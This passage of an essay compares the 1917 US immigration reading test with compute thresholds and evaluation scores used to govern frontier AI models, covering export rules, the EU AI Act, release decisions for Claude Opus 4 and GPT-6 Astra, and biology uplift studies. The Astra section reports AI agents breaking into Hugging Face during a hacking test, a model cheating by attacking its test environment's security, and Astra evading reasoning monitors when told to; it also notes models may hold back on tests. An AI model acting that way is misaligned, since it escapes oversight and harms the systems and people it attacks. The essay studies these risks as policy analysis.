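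Ganguli and Withrow also compared northern and southern Italy. Fewer southerners could read, but both regions were in a country at war throughout the period, and submarines had threatened Mediterranean shipping all along. Among Italians who came either before the Act passed or after the test began, southerners were 6 percentage points less likely than northerners to be in the later group. Ganguli and Withrow say in their introduction that some southern Italians hurried to arrive before the test, but they estimate that southerners were 2 points less likely than northerners to arrive from February to May. They also cite Yannay Spitzer and Ariell Zimran, who used height as a rough sign of literacy and found that the test made southern Italian emigrants a more select group.

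### How much of the fall was due to the test?

The Italian comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it removes many of the differences between countries. The main estimate of 70 per cent is harder to trust because it depends on the war having affected low-literacy and high-literacy countries equally, and the arrival figures for individual countries give reason to doubt that it did.

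| Nationality | Never went to school | Before the Act passed (about 5 months) | Before the test began (3 months) | After the test began (8 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 39% | 21,727 | 5,039 | 532 |
| Greece | 57% | 14,876 | 1,309 | 272 |
| Ireland | 47% | 4,645 | 204 | 30 |
| Spain | 50% | 2,608 | 2,678 | 720 |
| Germany | 36% | 1,101 | 52 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 21% | 7,457 | 1,028 | 484 |
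| Sweden | 8% | 4,093 | 303 | 822 |
| Norway | 11% | 3,230 | 579 | 985 |

Ganguli and Withrow class Germany and Ireland as low-literacy countries, although in the figures Congress had in 1896, illiteracy was rarer among German immigrants than among English ones. The US declaration of war on Germany on 6 April 1917 explains the lack of German arrivals much better than a reading test does. Irish arrivals had collapsed before the test began, probably because Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine attacks in February. The main estimate seems to weight each country equally, however few people it sent, so a mistake about Ireland or Germany matters as much as one about Italy.

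Spain is a useful comparison because it stayed neutral. It sent about 130 people a week before the Act passed, 200 a week in the spring and 90 a week once the test began. Spanish arrivals fell less than Swedish arrivals compared with the previous autumn and winter, even though half of all Spaniards had never been to school. But they more than halved from their spring level, while Swedish arrivals recovered strongly. Whether Spain supports the 70 per cent estimate therefore depends on which earlier period is used for comparison.

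Ganguli and Withrow tried to account for the war. They counted ships that submarines had damaged, captured or sunk, and found that losses had risen more among ships from high-literacy countries, chiefly Britain. If anything, this should have made it harder to detect an extra fall in arrivals from low-literacy countries. They also report that the effect remains significant without Britain. In a separate analysis, they controlled for each passenger's port of departure and still found that people from low-literacy countries were less likely to arrive after the test began. These checks make it less likely that submarines explain the whole result, but they don't solve the problem of Germany, where travel to America had become difficult for reasons unrelated to shipping losses.

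Other parts of the Act took effect on 1 May, four days before the test. Congress had doubled the tax on each arriving immigrant from $4 to $8, added new grounds for exclusion and introduced the fines on shipping companies. Counts for two-week periods cannot separate these changes from the reading test. The fines can reasonably be included in the test's effect, since they helped enforce it. But the tax would have discouraged poor people whether or not they could read, and poorer countries tended to have less schooling. Ganguli and Withrow accept that they are measuring the effect of the whole Act.

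A bigger limitation is that their data stop on 30 June 1917. Some people may have put off their journey until they had learned more about the test or until the war was over. According to figures reproduced by Unrau, about 284,000 immigrants came from Italy in the year to June 1914, the last before the war. About 222,000, nearly four-fifths as many, came in the year to June 1921, when the test had been in force for four years. Many Italians had been waiting for the war to end, so the 1921 total might have been higher without the test. But a lasting fall of 70 per cent looks very unlikely.

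The test probably kept immigrants away in the summer of 1917, especially southern Italians. By 1921, it was not keeping out enough Italians to satisfy those who wanted fewer of them.

### Rising literacy in Europe

One reason is that a larger share of Europeans could read by then. Goldin notes that primary-school enrolment had been rising in Italy, Spain, Romania and what became Yugoslavia since the mid-nineteenth century. Congress first drew up the test for the immigrants of the 1890s, but many of those who arrived after the war had been to school.

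The improvement was uneven. In the schooling figures that Ganguli and Withrow use for 1915, about 34 per cent of Italian men and 43 per cent of Italian women had never been to school, compared with 35 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women in Greece. These estimates cover everyone up to the age of 64, and the young adults most likely to emigrate had probably had more schooling than their parents. Some people also learned to read without going to school. Even so, a good many adults in these countries would have failed the test.

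The test may have led some people to learn to read. The blacksmith whom officials sent back from Ellis Island vowed to learn to read forty words and return, but Wallis does not say whether he did. The slips used ordinary words, and an adult with a few months and a patient teacher could probably have learned enough to read one. But schooling had been growing for decades before the test became law, so the test cannot have caused most of that growth.

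Goldin points out that Congress could have made the test harder. A harder test would have excluded more people, including more of the northern Europeans whom restrictionists wanted to admit.

### Quotas replace the test

Instead, Congress began to limit immigrants by nationality. It passed a temporary quota law in May 1921, at the end of a fiscal year in which about 805,000 immigrants had arrived. According to the Bureau of Immigration's *Annual Report of the Commissioner General of Immigration* (1922), the number of people admitted from a country each year could not exceed 3 per cent of the people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. No more than a fifth of a country's quota could enter in any one month. The law applied mainly to Europe and left out the countries of the Americas.

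Immigration fell immediately under the quota law, to 309,556 in the year to June 1922, and immigration from Italy fell from about 222,000 to about 40,000. Southern and eastern Europe, together with the Turkish territories in Asia, used 95 per cent of their quotas, while northern and western Europe used 46 per cent. The law therefore turned away people from the countries that worried restrictionists while hardly affecting Swedes or Germans, which is what Lodge had promised in 1896 that the reading test would do.

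Goldin compares the reading test with the later quotas by how many southern and eastern Europeans each would have let in. An average of 712,000 came each year between 1905 and 1914, and she estimates that a reading test would have reduced this to about 445,000. The 1921 law allowed 156,000 a year, and the laws of 1924 and 1929 allowed just over 20,000. Congress made most of this last cut in 1924 by lowering the quota to 2 per cent and basing it on the 1890 census, taken when far fewer southern and eastern Europeans lived in the country.

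Her figure of 445,000 comes from applying the forecast of 37.4 per cent to the arrivals of 1905 to 1914. It leaves out exemptions and any improvement in literacy, so the real test would have let in more people. The gap between the test and the quotas was therefore probably wider than in her comparison.

The 1921 quota law did not fine shipping companies for bringing people over the limit, and they competed to land as many passengers as they could before each quota ran out. The government let in 2,508 people above the quotas, including more than 1,000 under an order issued two days before Christmas, because sending them back would have caused great hardship. The Bureau of Immigration believed that fines would have prevented much of the trouble. In 1922 Congress introduced a fine of $200 per passenger, plus the fare, the same penalty companies already faced for bringing someone who could not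 read. If companies were this careless when mistakes cost them little, the earlier fine may well be one reason so few illiterate people reached Ellis Island.

People found ways around the quotas too. A European who had lived in another country in the Americas for a year was exempt, so several thousand went to Cuba, Mexico or South America to wait. Congress raised the required stay to five years in 1922.

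The *Emergency Quota Act of 1921* was more generous to some families than the reading test had been. It required officials, where possible, to give preference to the wives, parents, children, brothers and sisters of citizens and of immigrants who had applied for citizenship. But this preference applied only to the quota. Congress had kept the reading test, and a sister who received preference still had to pass it.

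With the quotas in place, the test kept out fewer and fewer people. According to Unrau's figures, officials rejected 258 people in all of the 1930s because they could not read.

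## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The 1917 literacy test stayed equally hard while a growing share of the Europeans who took it had been to school. A law that sorts AI models by training compute has a similar weakness because its threshold stays fixed while developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

Most compute cutoffs only give developers extra duties, but in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department used one to decide which AI models could leave the country. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. Most of the rule concerned computer chips, but it also extended those controls to AI models for the first time.

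### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau controlled a model's weights, also called its parameters. It warned that a terrorist group that obtained them even once could have the model's full abilities permanently.

Under the rule, a company needed a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions, but not at sites in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. For companies based anywhere else, officials would refuse a licence by default.

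The Bureau put no new limits on using a model over the internet. An Indian company could still pay to use the best American model, but to keep its own copy it would have needed a licence, which officials would normally have refused.

The Bureau gave two reasons for choosing 10^26. Weights of models below that level were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide to the rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), puts the cutoff at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so it caught no existing model. But in February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimated had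 passed 10^26.

### A cutoff that could only rise

Open-weight models were exempt, however much compute their developers had used. A company needed a licence to send its model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. The Bureau was following its usual practice of not controlling published material. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that, for now, their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed their risks.

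The exemption affected closed models too, because there is little point in guarding a model if anyone can download a better one. The Bureau therefore let the cutoff move. Let *A* be the number of operations that a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on a set of common benchmarks. The cutoff was then

the larger of 10^26 and *A*

If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export any closed model trained with less than that. Better training methods would normally reduce *A*, since developers could match the same open model with fewer operations. To give exporters certainty, the Bureau specified that more efficient training should not lower the cutoff, though improvements in open models could still raise it.

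This made sense for dropping controls that had become pointless. It did not keep the cutoff at a constant level of danger, which would have required lowering the cutoff as methods improved. It also meant that officials needed benchmark scores to apply a rule based on compute, because they had to measure how good the best open model was before they could calculate *A*.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for releasing advanced models in stages, describes open models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. The Bureau had promised to keep monitoring the risks from open models, but it never had to decide how far to raise the cutoff.

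On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule was still legally in effect a year later because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many people had thought the announcement ended the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

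The government never enforced the compute cutoff, so there is no record of it blocking exports, whether harmless or dangerous. The cutoff is useful as evidence because of how officials designed it.

### Cutoffs in Europe and California

The European Union set its cutoff ten times lower. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

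California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

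Neither cutoff denies anyone access to a model. A company can train a model with 10^27 operations and sell it to the public in Paris or Los Angeles, provided it carries out its duties. The Commission can order a model off the European market if its risks are serious enough, but not for a high operation count alone. A false positive therefore means some testing and paperwork for the developer, whereas under the export rule it could have left a foreign company without a copy of the model.

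### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers chose compute mainly because it is easy to use, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which also accepts that compute is an imperfect way to identify dangerous models.

Developers know how much compute a training run will use before they start it, so a regulator can learn that a very large model is coming months before anyone can test it. The developer can also work out in advance which duties will apply.

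The count is also simple to calculate. Suppose a model has *N* parameters and learns from *D* tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads. Processing one token takes about 2*N* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4*N* more. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the total for the simplest kind of network as

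training compute = 6*ND*

An official who doubts a company's training compute figure can compare it with the number of chips the company used and how long they ran. The figure is less open to dispute than an evaluation score, which depends on how hard the testers tried.

There is still some disagreement about what to include. Cravath (2026), another law firm, notes that models trained on images and sound as well as text can need even more operations, and that architecture and training method can change the total greatly. A company might cross a cutoff by teaching its model to recognise photographs, without making it any better at designing a weapon.

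The Bureau called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance among models with the same architecture, and on average it is. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another of the same design will almost certainly be better. But a law has to compare models that different companies built in different ways.

### Two models in the wrong order

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were both released in 2024. They make a useful comparison because their developers published the figures needed to calculate training compute. The leading American companies rarely publish these figures for their newest models.

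DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Since the formula counts operations actually performed, *N* is 37 billion:

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Meta used more than eleven times as much compute. DeepSeek then tested both models on the same benchmarks:

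| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 24.5% | 42.0% |

Llama and DeepSeek-V3 did equally well on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, but DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better at the harder tasks. Llama's training compute is well above the EU cutoff, while DeepSeek-V3's is about a third of it. Based on compute alone, European regulators would presume that Llama poses a systemic risk and that DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, does not.

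These benchmarks measure general ability, not danger, and a single pair cannot show how often ranking models by compute gives the wrong order. But a weaker model has probably used more compute among the most advanced models too. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about five months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains.

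### Three ways to get more from less

Better training methods account for much of the difference between Llama and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only about one twenty-third as much compute after three years to reach the same performance.

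EU negotiators agreed on a cutoff of 10^25 operations in December 2023. If the trend has continued, developers can now get the performance that 10^25 operations gave then with about 4 × 10^23. This figure is very uncertain, because the data end in 2023 and the estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months. That range implies that the compute needed has fallen to between a sixth and a 150th of its original level. Even a fall to a sixth would take a model from just above the EU cutoff to well below it.

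DeepSeek measured a more recent improvement in January 2025, after giving the base version of DeepSeek-V3 further training by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct answers. The share of problems it solved on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek later put the chip time for this further training at about 101,000 hours, about 4 per cent of the 2.8 million hours used to train the original model.

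Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, can save even more. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba in two ways. Reinforcement learning brought its score on the AIME to 47 per cent. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from DeepSeek's stronger reasoning model R1, brought the score to 72.6 per cent. The smaller model benefited from the compute DeepSeek had spent on R1, which a simple count of the smaller model's own training compute would leave out.

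The Bureau of Industry and Security had tried to account for computation done outside a model's own training run. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

This would have covered a company that trained a new model largely on the output of a secret, larger one. It would probably not have covered the kind of distillation DeepSeek carried out. Even if each of the 800,000 examples were 20,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the roughly 18 trillion that Alibaba's model had already been trained on. A 10 per cent minimum saves developers from tracing all the machine-written text in their data, but a small amount of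 very good data can greatly improve a model.

Users can also improve a model's results by using more computing power when they run it. When DeepSeek had its reinforcement-trained model attempt each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 71 to 86.7 per cent with no change in training compute. A regulator who knows only how a model was trained cannot tell how much computing power its users will apply to a problem, and a government or a large criminal group could afford far more than an ordinary customer.

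Rising literacy in Europe affected the results of the 1917 test in only one way, by letting more immigrants pass. A fixed compute cutoff becomes outdated in two ways. First, more models cross it as companies spend more on training. When the EU chose 10^25, OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of very few models at that level, but Epoch AI counted more than 30 by June 2025. Second, better methods allow increasingly capable models to stay below it. Raising or lowering the cutoff can correct for one of these changes, but not both.

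### Compute as a first filter

Like Koessler and colleagues, most defenders of compute cutoffs want to use them only to choose which models to test, and to base any restrictions on the test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as an initial filter because regulators can measure it early and check it from outside, but warns against using it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

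A hypothetical example shows how much difference it makes to test the models above a compute cutoff instead of banning them all. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a low cutoff picks out 200 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. A government that banned all 200 would block 182 harmless models. If it banned only those that failed a test that was right nine times in ten, it would block about 16 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones.

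The compute cutoffs in Europe and California mostly fit this defence, because crossing them leads to testing or disclosure. The export rule fits it poorly, because most foreign companies faced a presumption of denial once a model reached the cutoff, and the Bureau made no exemption for models that tests had shown to be harmless. The Bureau could reply that refusing first was safer because stolen weights cannot be recovered. That is a good reason for caution about powerful models, but it does little to justify using compute to identify them once they can be tested.

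A first filter also has to catch nearly all the dangerous models, because those it misses may never be tested. In the example, two dangerous models fall below the cutoff and go untested. EU law therefore lets the Commission classify a model below the cutoff as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. It also lets developers argue that a model above the cutoff is not a systemic risk. California's law has no similar way to cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

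*Training Compute Thresholds* also considers "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods. If a developer's methods were ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, 10^24 operations would count as 10^25. This would correct for the drift, but regulators would need to know how efficient each company's methods were. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that companies with closed models were getting more ability from the same computing resources through advances they kept to themselves. Regulators could estimate the adjustment by testing the finished model, but they would then be measuring capability itself, which compute was supposed to stand in for, and would have lost the early warning.

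The simpler remedy is to revise the cutoff. The European Commission can amend the EU's as technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Lowering the EU cutoff to 3 × 10^24 operations would bring in DeepSeek-V3, but also Meta's Llama 3 70B, an older and weaker model that took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train.

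## Evaluation scores in developers' release decisions

Once a developer has trained a model, it can test the model's abilities instead of guessing them from the computing power used in training. The large AI companies have written policies that link test results to safeguards, and they can still release a model that does alarmingly well. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 would help a beginner make a biological weapon. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. Both companies released these models with stronger safeguards.

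### Describing the danger

A company first describes the harm it fears, including who would cause it and how a model would help them. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new kind of weapon that would otherwise require one of the few hundred leading specialists.

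OpenAI has two capability levels for each danger it tracks. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. Under *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction alone.

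Most of these thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. Anthropic comes closest to a number in its threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would also count a doubling that it expected but had not yet observed, which matters because much of the acceleration would happen before anyone could measure it.

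Developers set thresholds only for the dangers they have written down. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's policy covers only specific, measurable harms. For example, OpenAI handles political persuasion separately, through rules on how people may use its products. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattack, the danger that delayed Astra.

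### From a test result to a decision

Somebody has to decide which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold written in words. Anthropic writes that AI is developing too fast for it to specify the evaluations in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's policy does not describe its evaluations in detail either. Immigrants in 1917 could learn what the test would be before they sailed, whereas a developer can decide which scores count as dangerous after seeing the results. This flexibility lets the developer replace a test that has become too easy, but it also gives people who want to release the model a say in which results would block its release.

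The company that builds a model usually also tests it and decides whether to release it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rival models already pose. Anthropic promises a full outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from its public risk report, although the Trust can ask for one at other times. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs.

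Elicitation, the way testers draw out a model's abilities, affects the result before anyone involved in the release decision sees it. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required testers to assume that attackers might steal a model or trick it into ignoring its safety training. They therefore tested versions without that training and considered how much a realistic attacker could improve the results. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with the wider permissions it planned for approved security workers, not with the settings ordinary customers get.

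Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once. They cannot prove in the same way that an ability is absent, because somebody may find a better method next month. The model might also hold back on purpose. A sensible developer therefore leaves a margin for error and acts when

measured score + margin ≥ danger score

The margin has to cover tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, chance variation in small tests, and any ability the model gains before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind explicitly includes a margin in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which pairs each threshold with a lower alert level that a model should reach first. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattack in 2025 but not the threshold, and Google sped up its work on safeguards in response.

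### Claude Opus 4: a danger Anthropic could not rule out

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, the company could release a model if it either showed that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or applied the stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a small uplift study in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group's plans scored an average of 25 per cent, and the Claude group's scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high.

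Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add a great deal of risk. The result was just under the 2.8 limit. But each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (if the averages were 50 and 38 per cent) or as high as 6.3 (if they were 76 and 12 per cent). Both extremes are unlikely, but a study this small could not show that the true ratio was below 2.8.

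Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because, unlike with its earlier models, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It never concluded that the model had done so. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

A false positive here did far less harm than one at Ellis Island. If Opus 4 was in fact harmless, Anthropic paid for filters it did not need and customers lost some answers on a narrow range of topics, but they could still buy the model. A developer can accept a wide margin for error when a model that crosses the threshold is filtered rather than banned.

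Anthropic has since loosened the link between thresholds and decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with two lists of measures. It plans to carry out the first list whatever its rivals do. The second is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

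The company's new risk reports, due every three to six months, must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. In making that judgment, the company may take into account what rivals' models can already do. The Bureau of Industry and Security used similar reasoning for its movable export cutoff. This reasoning is sound within limits, but if every company follows it, all of them can release more dangerous models without breaking their own policies.

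### GPT-6 Astra: a danger OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI's decision on Astra took 27 days from the first public warning to release.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
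| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Astra's early test results had alarmed the company, and so had an incident at about the same time, in which AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

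OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model first scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, and a perfect score cannot show how much more a model can do. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all made public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

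Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that took effect when someone opened a file, and used what it found in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. After this, OpenAI dropped the phrase "cannot rule out".

These last tests hardly used a proxy, since Astra did part of what OpenAI feared. The company still had to generalise, because its threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI described attacks on only a few pieces of software. It also had to decide how to respond to the result, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*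 (2026) makes it fairly clear that in August 2026 the company was therefore writing security rules for a model it had already built. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

The release then depended on a second group of scores, which measured safeguards. OpenAI wanted evidence that criminals could not easily misuse Astra and that the model would not start attacks of its own. To check for such attacks, testers set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident. They gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, so that a model could cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

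That result is encouraging, but six days after release OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in such tests does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere. The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It warned other customers that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. During development, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

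### Benchmark scores and beginners in biology

Nobody can run an equally direct test for biological weapons. Researchers have to use written questions or harmless laboratory work, and the two methods have given quite different impressions.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, is a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. The score does not measure danger directly, so this result does not show that anyone with an internet connection had a better adviser than most virologists.

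Zhang and colleagues tested how much AI models help beginners in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems with either AI models or only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were evidently not getting the most out of them. A company that tests a model with expert prompting may therefore overestimate what a beginner would achieve with it.

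The gain was much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt a series of practical tasks with AI models or with only the internet between June and August 2025. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the model reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

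So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people with models had finished, against five without, the difference could reasonably have been due to chance. The study does show that a model can outscore virologists in an examination without making beginners competent in the laboratory. In mid-2025, at least, benchmark scores made beginners seem more dangerous than they were. The scores may have been a better guide to the danger from trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and could tell good advice from bad.

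Studies like this one are also too slow for release decisions. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, companies had already replaced the models tested in the study. OpenAI, by comparison, had 27 days for Astra. A developer with so little time will use written tests and small trials, and allow a margin for what these miss.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

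Another reason a high score may not translate into harm is that benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can do, not how often it fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) measured the difference using 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

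Which standard matters depends on how the harm would happen. Suppose that a model succeeds at an attack with probability *p* each time, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network intrusion once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who ran it 22 times would have a 90 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Computer attacks are often easy to repeat, and the attacker usually learns immediately whether one has worked. Repeated failures may alert the defenders, but for this kind of threat a developer should still worry about the model's best performance.

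Making a weapon in a laboratory is closer to the opposite case. If a beginner has a 95 per cent chance of getting each of 20 steps right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. A skilled worker would notice a mistake and repeat the step, but a beginner may discover only weeks later that something has gone wrong, without knowing where. This may partly explain why the models that did so well on virology questions helped so little in the laboratory, although the study did not test this.

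A single average refusal rate would make a model look better protected than it is against an attacker who keeps trying, because the attacker needs only one success. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent. But if ten such requests were independent, Astra would have only a 41 per cent chance (0.915^10) of refusing them all. In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers and looks for accounts that keep trying. Its system card also includes a stricter test, which a model passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

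### Models that never leave the company

A count of the finished models that these policies permanently blocked would leave out models that developers held back before any formal refusal. Anyone who judged the policies by that count would probably conclude that they did very little. Counts of rejections at Ellis Island similarly left out people whom a steamship company had declined to carry.

There appear to be several such models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, most unnamed, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people at both companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The public has seen a little of what the unreleased models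 can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has confirmed some of the delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring.

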